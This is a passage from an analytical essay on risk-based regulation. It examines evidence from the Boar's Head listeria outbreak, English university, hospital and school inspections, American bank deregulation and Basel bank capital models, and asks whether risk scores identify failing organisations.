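The Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) groups plants that make ready-to-eat meat by how they control listeria. The safest group treats the finished product to kill the bacteria and also adds something to stop them growing. A second group does one of these, and a third relies on cleaning alone. The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt was in the third group, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025). FSIS sampled the plant every month, the agency's highest frequency, but did not detect the problem, according to Beach's *Food Safety and Inspection Service reports on Boar's Head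 investigation* (2025). FSIS was therefore right to classify the plant as needing close attention, but the plant could keep passing the tests that this classification triggered.

The outbreak investigation showed how easily a contaminated plant could pass testing. In July 2024, while people were falling ill, investigators took 81 samples at the plant, and only one, from a pallet jack, tested positive. If inspectors had taken one sample a month, each with the same 1-in-81 chance of testing positive, they would have had about a 14 per cent chance of finding listeria over a year. This is a rough calculation, since contamination varies from week to week and investigators choose where to swab.

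The inspectors on site, who worked for the state of Virginia under an agreement with FSIS, had better evidence. They had recorded meat residue on equipment from the previous day, condensation dripping on exposed food, and cracked floors that held moisture. MEAT+POULTRY's *USDA reports Boar's Head plant with 'inadequate sanitation practices'* (2025) counted 69 violations in the year to August 2024. In 2022 federal officials had carried out a more thorough assessment and warned that such lapses could affect food safety if the plant did not deal with them properly. They still concluded that "No follow up visit is necessary", according to a passage quoted in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?*, a blog post by Marler, a lawyer who specialises in food poisoning cases.

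The plant had to correct each violation, and each time the case was closed. FSIS acknowledged that inspectors also need to recognise when repeated violations are signs of a deeper failure. It already had an algorithm that produced a monthly list of plants with high violation rates, and district offices used the list to help decide where to send a team for a full assessment. FSIS now plans to revise the algorithm, using new weekly checks for warning signs such as leaks, construction work and positive results from the company's own tests.

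Inspectors had also found problems at other Boar's Head plants, recording mould, insects and dripping condensation in Indiana, Arkansas and elsewhere in Virginia over about six years, according to Fortune (2025). A regulator that scored each plant separately could miss a problem in how the company ran all of them. When the Jarratt plant prepared to reopen in August 2025, FSIS took over its inspection from the state and promised 90 days of closer monitoring (Henderson, 2025, *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials at Plant*).

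The warning signs at Jarratt are much easier to see now than they were in 2022. The other Boar's Head plants had similar records but no known outbreak, and FSIS has not published how many plants across the industry have such records. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a rule strict enough to flag Jarratt would also have sent inspectors to ten other plants or a thousand.

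## Finding and improving failing universities, schools and hospitals

A regulator also has to visit organisations without warning signs to learn how often a warning sign is a false alarm. Two English regulators did so in the 2010s. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care, promised to inspect every National Health Service hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) by July 2016, regardless of risk. The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which checked standards in higher education, reviewed nearly every university and college. Both sectors also produce a lot of data, so researchers could test whether the figures available before each visit would have identified the organisations that then did badly.

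### Thirteen failing universities

In 2011 the government asked the QAA to become "genuinely risk-based", using a set of data to decide how often an institution had a full review, and perhaps whether it had one at all. The funding council, Hefce, dropped the idea after 71 per cent of responses to its consultation raised concerns about the data, but revived it in 2015. By then Alex Griffiths, a doctoral student at King's College London, had tested whether it could work. Griffiths and the QAA's head of research, Halford, concluded in *Zen and the art of risk assessment* that the ability of data to predict the outcome of reviews was "extremely limited".

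*Written Evidence from Alex Griffiths*, submitted to Parliament, describes how he paired each of 858 reviews from 2007 to 2014 with the latest data available beforehand. For universities he had 1,690 indicators, covering student surveys, graduates' jobs, staffing, finance and applications, as well as changes over time in many of these. He then used machine learning to search for the combination that best separated unsatisfactory institutions from satisfactory ones. He built separate models for further education colleges that taught degree courses and for "alternative providers", which are mostly private.

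The best model for universities used three indicators: a rise in the share of mature students among successful applicants, overspending on research budgets, and a rise in the share of staff paid from the university's own funds. Griffiths chose them for their statistical power and did not suggest that they cause bad teaching.

The table shows how the models would have done if the QAA had reviewed the riskiest providers first. The random-choice columns are calculated from his totals. If 13 failures are spread randomly among 184 reviews, the last one comes, on average, at about review 172 (13 × 185 ÷ 14).

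| | Universities | Colleges | Alternative providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 184 | 131 | 235 |
| Unsatisfactory | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| Failures in the half the model ranked riskier | 11 | 18 | 28 |
| Failures expected in a random half | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| Reviews needed to find every failure, using the model | 174 | 102 | about 188 |
| Reviews needed to find every failure, in random order | 172 | 126 | 229 |

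Whether the university model looks useful depends on the regulator's aim. It put 11 of the 13 failures in the riskier half, but to find all 13 the QAA would have had to review 174 of the 184 universities, and a random order would also have required reviewing almost all of them. Times Higher Education's *Risk-based quality assessment ‘cannot work’, study concludes* (2015) reported an error rate of 92.5 per cent, which is the share of those 174 reviews that would have found nothing wrong. The rate is less damning than it sounds, because failure was so rare that reviewing all 184 universities would have given 92.9 per cent.

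The more serious problem is that Griffiths had to build the university model from the same reviews that the table uses to judge it. With 1,690 indicators and only 13 failures, some indicators will match the failures by chance. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 85 would do so even if none were related to quality, and Griffiths found no more matches than chance would produce. When he applied the model to newer data, it ranked three of the country's top ten universities among the most likely to fail. The college model did worse than chance on new reviews. The model for alternative providers did slightly better than chance on reviews he had held back, but the difference was not statistically significant.

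The "best" model also depended on the data he started with. An earlier conference version, *Zen and the art of risk assessment* (2015), started with 665 indicators and selected two, concerning staff and students. With hindsight, that model would have found five unsatisfactory universities in its first nine reviews. This result might have persuaded a regulator to adopt the model, but it did not carry over to the later analysis.

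Griffiths concluded that a risk-based approach using the available data was not feasible in higher education. For universities, that conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, since 13 failures are too few to reveal a modest pattern. Among alternative providers, small, young ones that had never had a review failed more often, which is at least a plausible pattern. But Hefce was proposing to replace regular reviews with student outcomes data, and nobody had shown that such data could find the failures.

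The QAA's director of quality development, Ian Kimber, agreed that metrics would not work alone and said that a regulator had to interpret them in context. Griffiths doubted that this would help. In an LSE magazine in 2016, he cited hundreds of studies in which simple rules predicted better than experts. Experts can still have an advantage if they know something that isn't in the data, as Gujarat's pollution officials seem to have done. The Office for Students, which replaced Hefce as the regulator of English universities in 2018, also uses data on student outcomes to help decide which providers to investigate.

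### A risk score for hospitals

Between 2005 and 2009 hundreds of patients died needlessly at a trust in Mid Staffordshire. A public inquiry in 2013 concluded that the CQC had to monitor risk, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, an account by Britain's public research funder. The CQC introduced a system called Intelligent Monitoring the same year. It drew on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, reports from whistle-blowers and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. A trust got 0 points on an indicator for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk, and the CQC combined the points with equal weight:

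risk score = points ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

Suppose 100 indicators apply to a trust, and it gets 1 point on four of them and 2 points on another. Its score is 6 out of a possible 200, or 3 per cent, which would put it in the fifth of six bands. A score of 7 per cent was enough to put a trust in the top, riskiest band.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the ratings from 103 inspections of 90 trusts. The inspections began on average 77 days after the CQC published the score. Large teams of inspectors and clinicians rated each trust outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

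The researchers first counted the top three bands as high risk, as the CQC did, and the two lowest ratings as poor performance. Of the 50 high-risk trusts, 39 (78 per cent) performed poorly, as did 43 of the 53 low-risk trusts (81 per cent). The classification was right for 49 of the 103 trusts (47.6 per cent), while predicting poor performance for every trust would have been right for 80 per cent.

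They then asked the easier question of whether the scores could identify the 13 trusts with the worst rating, "inadequate". Of the several cut-offs they tried, the best counted only the top band as high risk. It classified 75 of the 103 trusts correctly, or 72.8 per cent. A comparison with two crude alternatives shows that this measure is misleading, even though 72.8 per cent is much higher than 47.6 per cent.

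| Rule | Trusts classed correctly | Trusts to inspect | Inadequate trusts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the top band | 75 (73%) | 27 | 6 of 13 |
| Inspect 27 trusts at random | about 70 (68%) | 27 | 3 or 4 of 13 |
| Call no trust inadequate | 90 (87%) | 0 | 0 of 13 |

The most accurate rule is useless because it finds no failing trusts. It scores well only because 90 of the 103 trusts were not inadequate. When a rating has a low base rate, meaning that few trusts receive it, a rule can be right most of the time by never predicting it. The number of failures found for a given number of inspections is a better measure. In the top band, inspectors found about one inadequate trust in every 4.5 inspections, compared with one in every 11 elsewhere.

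By that measure the score may have been some help in deciding where to inspect first. But it was not a safe guide to which trusts to leave alone, since 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts were outside the top band. Even the modest advantage is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 times in 100, and Griffiths and colleagues had picked the most favourable cut-off. The CQC may also have brought some inspections forward because of information the score left out, which could have made the score look better or worse than it was.

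Targeting had little to offer in any case, because 82 of the 103 inspections ended in one of the two lowest ratings, so inspectors were likely to find problems wherever they went. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that the CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, or to choose trusts at random, even if cuts meant longer gaps between visits.

### Better weights and better data

The CQC's score counted a high death rate and a low uptake of flu vaccine equally, so giving more weight to the indicators that matter most might have improved it. In *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tested this by using regression to find the weights on 57 indicators that best matched the ratings of the 120 trusts with complete data. Their model predicted the right rating for 72 per cent of these trusts, while calling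 every trust "requires improvement" would have been right for 62 per cent. Several weights made no sense, because they implied that a trust with a worse result on an indicator would get a better rating.

Allen and colleagues then fitted the weights to the half of the trusts that the CQC rated first and used them to predict the ratings of the rest. The model was right for 100 per cent of the first half and 24 per cent of the second, one percentage point better than chance. A model with 57 weights fitted to about 60 trusts can match almost any set of ratings, even invented ones. The later trusts also had more good ratings, which made the test harder, but a regulator halfway through its inspections would have faced the same difficulty. Machine-learning methods did no better.

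There are far more general practices, the local surgeries where patients see a family doctor, so a model is less likely to match their ratings by luck. *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) fitted a model to 5,988 practices and predicted the correct rating for 79.7 per cent of them. Inspectors had rated 80.5 per cent of the practices "good", so predicting "good" every time would have been slightly more accurate. The model identified none of the 172 inadequate practices and predicted that 140 of them were good.

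Yet Picker (2021), a charity that surveys patients, reported that answers to some questions in the national survey of GP patients could identify practices at higher risk of a poor rating. Both findings can be true. If 4 per cent of all practices are inadequate and 12 per cent of those with unhappy patients are, patient dissatisfaction is a useful warning. But a model that has to predict the most likely rating for each practice will still predict "good" for nearly all of them.

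Patients' comments also gave better results for hospitals. In *Wisdom of patients*, Griffiths and Leaver (2017) collected comments from NHS websites, Facebook and Twitter, put them on a scale of one to five stars, and averaged the previous 90 days' comments for each hospital or trust on the day its inspection began. Inspectors rated 70 of the 80 hospitals with the lowest averages (87.5 per cent) as inadequate or requiring improvement, compared with 72 per cent of all 262 hospitals. They had not fitted the averages to past ratings, so overfitting is much less likely to explain the result.

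Patients' comments were no better than Intelligent Monitoring at finding the very worst trusts, however. The 50 trusts with the lowest average scores from patients, about a quarter of the total, included 9 of the 22 rated inadequate, while Intelligent Monitoring's top risk band, also about a quarter of trusts, had included 6 of 13. Patients were better at recognising good hospitals, and none of the six outstanding hospitals was among the lowest 80. Some of the agreement between patients and inspectors may arise because inspectors listen to patients. Hospitals could try to manipulate the comments if the CQC relied on them, though Griffiths and Leaver thought the volume of comments would limit the effect.

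The CQC replaced Intelligent Monitoring with a system called CQC Insight. According to UKRI, the CQC told a parliamentary committee that it had looked for the indicators, and combinations of indicators, most strongly related to ratings. That is a sensible start, but it is also how the university models went wrong, so Insight would need to be tested on inspections not used to design it. Allen and colleagues recommended that regulators run such tests while choosing indicators. They also wanted figures for individual hospitals and specialties, trends over time, and raw data in place of the three risk categories.

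### Why scores and inspections disagree

Poor indicators are the most obvious explanation. Most of the data described whole trusts, but the quality of care varies within them. Henry Rothstein, who worked on the 2016 study, gave UKRI the example of a hospital that gets a single score despite having world-class stroke care and poor maternity care. Sorting results into three categories lost more information. Among the indicators of safety, 94 per cent of the results fell into "no evidence of risk". A trust that narrowly passed every indicator would have looked safer than one that narrowly failed a single indicator and did very well on the rest. Adding data alone can't solve this. LSE's *Predicting Quality Failure*, a summary of a 2016 discussion among regulators, warned that the more indicators there are, the more easily a single important signal can get lost.

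The inspectors may also have been inconsistent. If different teams would rate the same hospital differently, even a perfect risk score would often fail to match the rating. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, asked 286 members of CQC inspection teams to rate ten short descriptions of hospital services. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual inspectors reached 0.79 and simulated groups of five reached 0.85. They agreed much less about whether a problem concerned, say, safety or leadership, where groups of five reached only 0.55. For one description, 51 per cent chose "requires improvement" and 48 per cent chose "good".

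These figures probably overstate how consistent real inspections are, because everyone read the same evidence. On a real visit, inspectors also choose which wards to see and whom to talk to. Some of the people Boyd and colleagues interviewed thought that experienced clinicians gave more generous ratings because they knew how a low rating would affect staff.

For *Reliability of short school inspections*, Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, sent two inspectors to inspect the same school independently on the same day. They agreed on the outcome in 22 of 24 cases, as Dickens reported in Schools Week. But short inspections were for schools that Ofsted already considered good, so inspectors could often agree by chance. If each inspector confirmed nine schools in ten and picked the tenth at random, the two would still agree 82 per cent of the time. With only 24 schools, the observed 92 per cent is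 hard to distinguish from that. In a later study of lesson observations, reliability was about 0.65 between two of Ofsted's most experienced inspectors, and about 0.55 when one of them worked with a less experienced colleague, according to Schools Week.

The remaining possibility is that scores and inspections measure different things. Griffiths thought they did in higher education, where the data might accurately describe a university's finances and students, and reviewers might accurately judge its procedures, with little connection between the two. The CQC's ratings also cover much more than clinical results, including whether staff are caring and how well managers lead.

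Scores and inspections are both meant to reduce harm. *A Comparison of Regulatory Maternity Unit Ratings With Clinical Outcomes* (Henderson, Gurol‐Urganci and colleagues, 2025) compared CQC ratings of 156 English maternity units with the outcomes of 501,719 births in 2018-19. Severe complications affected 1.2 per cent of mothers in units rated outstanding, 1.3 per cent in those rated good and 1.0 per cent in those rated inadequate or requiring improvement. For babies, the figures were 4.3, 4.0 and 3.4 per cent respectively. After adjusting for differences between the women and between the units, Henderson and colleagues found no association between ratings and severe harm.

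The ratings may still have value, because hospital records may miss some of what makes care unsafe, and better units may record complications more fully. Only 11 units in the study were rated outstanding, so the estimates for that group are imprecise. But if maternity ratings are such a poor guide to injuries, a score might predict injuries without predicting the rating, or predict the rating perfectly without predicting injuries. A weak match between scores and ratings therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, but it does mean that the CQC could not rely on the scores to find the hospitals its own inspectors would fail.

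The CQC introduced a new assessment framework in 2023. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2024 review, which found that the CQC's method of calculating ratings was unclear, many services had no rating, and some inspectors had no experience of healthcare.

### Whether a failing grade helps pupils

There is little evidence that inspections improve hospitals. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found only "small and mixed effects" when it tried to measure the impact of CQC inspections and ratings, and Allen and colleagues cite a study that found no effect on emergency department performance. The effects of inspection are easier to study in schools because pupils sit national exams that school inspectors do not mark.

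A comparison of exam results before and after a failed inspection would be distorted by regression to the mean. Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, avoided this with a regression discontinuity design, which compared English secondary schools that only just failed with schools that only just passed. Inspectors grade each school overall and on 19 to 65 separate points, depending on the year. The separate grades show how close a school came to the line between passing and failing. Near that line, whether a school passes depends largely on small differences in inspectors' judgement, so the two groups should be alike in other ways.

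In the schools that narrowly failed, pupils' scores then rose by about 10 per cent of a standard deviation, equivalent to each pupil getting one grade higher in one or two of their best eight subjects. Little changed in the first year, most of the gain came in the second, and it lasted into the third. This timing makes sense because the exams follow two-year courses. Results also rose in compulsory subjects such as English and maths, so schools had not simply moved pupils to easier subjects. Pupils of middle and high ability gained about equally, but the least able gained little.

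The penalty for these schools was mild. Ofsted issued a "notice to improve", inspected them again about a year later, and put no restrictions on how they operated. Allen and Burgess thought the stigma probably mattered most to head teachers and governors. Heads may also have been motivated by concern for their careers, since Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2026) found that a school's inspection rating substantially affects its head's salary and chance of leaving state education.

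*Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain, 2015) used the timing of inspections, as some studies of American workplaces have done, to measure how a failing grade affects primary schools. It compared schools that failed early in the school year, and had about eight months to respond before the national tests, with schools that failed after the tests, too late to affect that year's results. Because all the schools failed, any difference in test scores should come from having had time to react. Hussain found that a failing grade raised scores, with no sign that schools had achieved this by gaming the tests.

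The working-paper version of *Subjective performance evaluation in the public sector* adds that at least some of the gains lasted and that pupils with the lowest earlier attainment gained most. Allen and Burgess found the opposite pattern across pupils in secondary schools. Secondary schools under pressure may concentrate on pupils close to an important exam threshold, as some American schools have done, but neither study shows whether this explains the difference.

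Together these findings are better evidence than any available for hospitals, and they concern pupils' learning rather than the number of problems inspectors found. According to Allen and Burgess, an earlier study, Rosenthal (2004), found no gain after Ofsted visits and a fall in results in the year of the visit. The studies are compatible, because Rosenthal looked at inspections in general and the later work looked at schools that failed them. Inspections might do little for most schools and still help those that fail.

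The study by Allen and Burgess leaves two gaps for a regulator deciding where to send inspectors. Inspectors had visited both groups of schools, so the gain came from the failing grade and what followed it, and the effect of the visit alone is unknown. The study also provides little evidence about the very worst schools, which a risk score ought to rank first. Inspectors believed the leaders of schools that narrowly failed could improve them, while leaders of schools in the lower category, "special measures", had not shown that they could. The preventable harm might therefore be greater at a mediocre school than at a terrible one, as with the warehouses and foundries in the earlier example. Ofsted could test this by choosing at random which schools at each level of risk to inspect first, then comparing their exam results with those of schools it had not yet inspected.

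## What happens to organisations left alone as low risk

English schools also provide evidence on the third premise, that regulators can safely leave alone organisations rated low risk. Between 2012 and November 2020, the Department for Education exempted "outstanding" primary and secondary schools from routine inspection, to relieve them of what ministers saw as a burden and give them more freedom.

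### Eight years without routine inspection

Ofsted still assessed each exempt school's risk using exam results, staffing figures, complaints and other data. It could visit a school if these raised concerns or if the school changed a great deal, for example by taking on a new age group. In 2018/19 it inspected 11 per cent of the exempt schools.

Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) gives rounded figures for what happened to the schools. Of the 3,900 that held the top grade when the exemption began, about 1,900 lost it, usually after a risk assessment had triggered an inspection. Another 570 were inspected and kept it, and 1,400 kept it because they were not inspected. About 1,500 other schools earned the grade in the meantime, so 3,400 held it at the end. By then, 43 per cent of the exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a full inspection.

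A school can change a great deal in that time. Many exempt schools had new heads and governors, and many had become academies, which are state schools run by trusts instead of local councils. An academy is legally a new school, but it inherited the old school's exemption. Other schools got the grade soon after opening. Tes' *Hit the ground running and avoid inspection for ever* counted 43 new schools that Ofsted had rated outstanding, all but five of them before they had pupils in every year group.

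When routine inspections restarted in September 2021, Ofsted went first to the outstanding schools that had waited longest. In 2021/22 it gave 371 of them a full inspection, on average more than 13 years after their last. Only 17 per cent stayed outstanding, while 62 per cent fell to "good", 17 per cent to "requires improvement" and 4 per cent to "inadequate". The chief inspector, Amanda Spielman, said the results showed that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better" (Whittaker, *Four in five 'outstanding' schools lose top Ofsted grade*).

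### Whether the exemption made schools worse

Many grades would probably have fallen even if no school had got worse. Ofsted introduced a new inspection framework in 2019, with more emphasis on the curriculum and a higher bar for the top grade. Of the exempt schools, 82 per cent had never had an inspection under that framework or the one before it, and about a fifth had last had a lighter inspection that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. Regression to the mean would also have lowered some grades, because some schools had probably got the top grade partly by luck.

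Ofsted warned that a lower grade might reflect a decline from years earlier, under different leaders. It also warned that the schools it visited first might not be typical, and later results support this. The table combines figures on full inspections from Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024).

| Grade before the inspection | Result | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | September to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
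| Outstanding | Stayed outstanding | 16% | 21% | 36% |
| Good | Good or better | 61% | 75% | 78% |
| Requires improvement | Good or better | 69% | 74% | 78% |

Over the whole of 2023/24, 40 per cent of outstanding schools kept the grade, according to Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* The schools inspected later had gone a shorter time without a visit, so they should have done better if neglect makes schools decline. They should also have done better if their old grades came from a tougher, more recent standard. Schools with lower grades, which had no exemption, improved over the same period too. Either inspectors had become more generous or schools had learned what the new framework required. A former senior inspector told Whittaker that inspectors had grown gentler after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to the death of Ruth Perry,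 a head teacher. Ofsted said there was "no clear reason" for the rise.

To find out whether the exemption harmed pupils, researchers would need to compare exempt schools with similar schools that Ofsted kept inspecting. Schools that narrowly missed the top grade before 2012 might be a suitable comparison group, much as Allen and Burgess used schools that narrowly passed. Researchers could compare the two groups' exam results before and after 2012, since any gap in the earlier years would reflect the grade, not the exemption. Ofsted's figures include no such comparison.

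The inspections are better evidence about Ofsted's risk assessments, which the 371 schools had been through many times without raising enough concern to prompt a visit. In 2018/19, when Ofsted still chose exempt schools mainly because it had concerns about them, 86 per cent of the primaries and 75 per cent of the secondaries it inspected lost their outstanding grade, according to Whittaker's *Twofold rise in secondaries losing outstanding rating under Ofsted clampdown*. In 2021/22, when it chose them by how long they had waited, the figures were the same. If the risk assessments had separated strong schools from weak ones, the schools inspected in 2021/22 should have done much better.

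The schools left alone may have been better than their results suggest, because they faced the tougher standard. Visits prompted by concerns also found serious declines more often. Schools Week counted 84 of 305 schools (28 per cent) that fell below "good" during seven months of the exemption, compared with 21 per cent in 2021/22. The risk assessments were therefore some help in finding the worst schools, but they left many weak ones alone.

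Whether the number of false negatives is high depends on what a regulator is worried about. Most of the 83 per cent dropped only from outstanding to good, which is not failing. The more relevant false negatives are the schools that fell below good, about 78 of the 371, including about 15 rated inadequate. Exam results suggest that the biggest falls were real. FFT Education Datalab's *Previously outstanding secondary schools* (2022) compared schools' Progress 8 scores, which measure how far secondary pupils advance compared with others who started at the same level. In the 2022 exams, schools that inspectors had just rated inadequate had clearly different scores from schools that had stayed outstanding, but the scores of the "good" and "requires improvement" schools overlapped a lot.

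Whatever caused the lower grades, parents had been relying on outdated ones. A parent could have chosen a primary school based on a grade that Ofsted awarded before any of its pupils were born. The Department for Education acknowledged in *88% of schools now rated good or outstanding* (2022) that parents rely greatly on the ratings when they choose a school and that the exemption had deprived them of current information.

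### Lighter rules for some American banks

Exempt schools kept the same legal duties as other schools and lost only the inspections. In 2018 the US Congress went further and removed some duties from a group of banks. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had imposed extra rules on companies that own banks and have assets above $50 billion. They had to plan how they could be wound up, limit how much they could lose if any one trading partner failed, and run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession. The 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion. Companies with assets between $50 billion and $100 billion were exempt immediately, but the Federal Reserve could still apply the rules case by case to those between $100 billion and $250 billion.

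*Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) studied 91 bank groups from the start of 2015 to early 2020. It compared the 20 groups that had assets between $50 billion and $250 billion with 71 smaller ones, using the same before-and-after method as the study of the Dallas thrifts. Its main measure was the growth of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe bond of the same value.

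After the law passed, the risk-weighted assets of the affected groups grew about 2 percentage points a quarter faster than the comparison predicted, or about 8 points a year. This is a large difference, since the average for all 91 groups was about 2.5 per cent a quarter. Their share prices also became more volatile and fell further on the stock market's worst days. An earlier draft, *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, reports that most of the extra balance-sheet growth was in assets with a high risk weight. The groups became more profitable and spent a smaller share of their costs on data processing, auditors and consultants, as supporters of the law had wanted.

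The main result held up in several checks. Chronopoulos and colleagues found no effect when they pretended that the law had passed in late 2016, or when they assigned banks to the affected group at random. But faster growth in risk-weighted assets doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, because a bank that lends more will have more of them even if each new loan is as safe as the old ones. Capital also fell relative to risk-weighted assets at the affected groups, compared with the others, which is stronger evidence of greater danger.

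There is little sign of actual losses. Loans between 30 and 89 days overdue rose slightly at the affected groups, but the rise was only marginally significant, and loans overdue for longer did not detectably increase. The data cover less than two years after the law, all before the pandemic, and stop three years before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Hirtle and colleagues found that supervision affects bad loans mainly around recessions, so less than two years without a recession may be too short to reveal an effect.

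The comparison is also weak because every affected group was bigger than every group it was compared with, so anything else that changed for larger banks in 2018 could look like an effect of the law. The law also eased some rules for smaller banks. The draft claims that well-governed banks increased their risk less than others, by 1.4 points a quarter compared with 2.2, but the margins of error are too wide to support this.

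### Why a low score can mislead

Black and Baldwin's two-part article *When risk-based regulation aims low* (2012) points out that in practice "low risk" means low priority. A regulator may limit the number of sites it classes as high risk to what its staff can handle. Where risky firms pay higher fees, as they do to the British environmental agencies, the regulator also has a reason to keep firms in the higher categories. A site's risk label therefore depends partly on the regulator's budget.

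A regulator can score every site accurately and still miss a large combined risk. Suppose thousands of farmers each wash a little effluent from their milking parlours into the same river system. Each farm is a low risk, but together they could do serious damage. The regulator would see this if it scored activities rather than sites.

Organisations also change after a regulator has scored them. Black and Baldwin classify low risks by whether they are low by nature or only because somebody manages them well, and by whether they are likely to change or build up before the regulator's next review. The table uses examples of organisations already described.

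| | Unlikely to change before the next review | May change or build up |
|---|---|---|
| **Low by nature** | Newsagent selling only wrapped sweets | One of thousands of farms draining into a river |
| **Low because of good management** | Factory with reliable safety equipment and settled managers | Outstanding school about to lose its head |

The school exemption treated every outstanding school as if it belonged in the left-hand column, even though schools are outstanding because of the people who run them, and those people eventually leave. The American law has a similar problem. If the affected banks looked safe in 2018 partly because they had spent years under the stricter rules, their good record was a poor reason for removing those rules.

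Black and Baldwin cite two studies, one of them on American workplace safety, which found that the interval between inspections has little or no effect on how quickly firms start breaking the rules again. This supports inspecting a well-run site every three years instead of every year. It is much weaker evidence for a gap of 13 years, and the studies concerned compliance, not harm.

### Remedies and what they cost

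The simplest remedy is a minimum inspection rate, so that even the lowest-scoring organisation eventually gets a visit. One visit to each of the 1,400 schools that had none would have taken only about 175 inspections a year over the eight years. Ofsted carried out 7,239 inspections in 2022/23, according to Tes' *Ofsted*, so this is about one-fortieth of its total in a busy year. Instead, the government had to give Ofsted extra money to inspect every school by August 2025, although the pandemic caused part of the backlog.

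Ofsted has continued to inspect lower-performing schools more often than high-performing ones since the exemption ended, according to its *The ‘achievement’ grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* (2026).

A minimum inspection rate requires far more work where low-risk sites are numerous. England and Wales have more than 350,000 septic tanks, which treat sewage from homes and small businesses not connected to the sewers. Visiting each one every ten years would take 35,000 inspections a year. A fixed minimum can also pull inspectors away from more dangerous places, as the FDA's five-year deadline for low-risk food plants may have done. For septic tanks, Black and Baldwin's workshop of regulators suggested testing the water in rivers and lakes first, then looking more closely where it was dirty. The workshop also proposed a few random visits, advice to owners through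 parish councils, and work with manufacturers on better tanks.

Shorter visits can make a minimum inspection rate cheaper. Since the exemption ended, Ofsted has usually given schools that earned the top grade after September 2015 an ungraded inspection, which can't change the grade but can raise concerns. It found concerns at 59 per cent of the first 130 formerly exempt schools it inspected this way, and planned to return to those schools about a year later for a full inspection. But parents still see the old grade until then.

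Random checks test the risk scores, as Hampton wanted, and do so faster than a minimum inspection rate. If a fifth of exempt schools had fallen below good, as was the case among those inspected in 2021/22, then 20 random visits would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 100 visits a year, Ofsted could have estimated the share to within about 8 percentage points, and would have known long before 2020 whether its risk assessments were missing weak schools.

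Random inspection is much less useful when failure is rare. Suppose that one low-risk site in a hundred is dangerous. A regulator that made 100 random visits would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no dangerous sites. It would need about 300 visits without a bad result to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a hundred. A regulator of a few dozen large firms can't get that assurance from a sample, and would do better to visit them all.

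Most random visits find nothing wrong, so they lower a regulator's hit rate and are easy to cut when money is short. Black and Baldwin note that British environmental regulators were partly funded by charges linked to inspections, so fewer visits meant less income, whereas a regulator funded by taxes saves money by making fewer visits. They argue that random checks are not unfair to the firms chosen, which have merely had bad luck, and that publicity can make the checks a deterrent. The deterrent is weaker when inspections are rare. Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years, according to a 2007 parliamentary report cited by Black and Baldwin, and a careless employer might accept the risk of being inspected.

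Ratings could also expire. If outstanding grades had lapsed after, say, five years, parents would not have kept relying on grades from 2007, even if Ofsted had no inspectors to spare. Black and Baldwin's question about change suggests that a rating should last only as long as the organisation can be expected to stay roughly the same. A rating could lapse early after a major change, such as a new head, a merger or a conversion to an academy.

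The drawback is that the regulator must either renew each rating or admit that it has no current one. After its staff cuts, for example, the Dutch food inspectorate had no basis for ranking many food businesses, but its inspectors knew which businesses they had no information about.

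## Risk information supplied by the regulated firms

A rating can be up to date and still wrong, because regulators often get much of the information behind it from the firm. The fourth premise of the case for risk-based regulation is that this information is true. OSHA relied on employers' own injury records, and Canada's food agency relies on a questionnaire that plants fill in.

Regulators have good reasons to ask firms for information about their own risks. Gujarat's pollution board is responsible for about 20,000 plants, and measuring one plant's emissions takes a trained team and a laboratory. A large bank may run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and its staff know the borrowers. A sewage works discharges day and night, but an inspector sees it for a few hours.

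The risk information a firm supplies becomes less reliable once it determines how much the firm must pay or hold in reserve, or how much oversight it must accept. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law. Without lying, a firm can choose the more flattering of two reasonable methods, leave out a loan officer's doubts, or take its readings on a good day. Researchers have tested how much this happens among banks in Germany and the United States, and among pollution auditors in Gujarat.

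### How a lower estimate saves a bank capital

International rules on bank capital come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. Its first agreement, in 1988, set the minimum for a loan in this way:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

Under the first Basel agreement, almost every loan to a company had a risk weight of 100 per cent, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent, however risky the borrower was. Riskier borrowers pay more interest, so the rule gave banks an incentive to lend to them. The second agreement, Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks calculate the weights from their own estimates. The most important estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year.

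*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) calculates how a bank's own estimate of default risk affects the capital required for an average large American corporate loan. If the bank puts the chance of default at 1.5 per cent, the risk weight is about 90 per cent. If it puts the chance at 0.8 per cent, the weight is about 75 per cent, and the capital required for a $100 million loan falls from $7.2 million to $6 million. The bank can use the $1.2 million difference to support another $20 million of similar lending, although the first borrower's chance of default has not changed.

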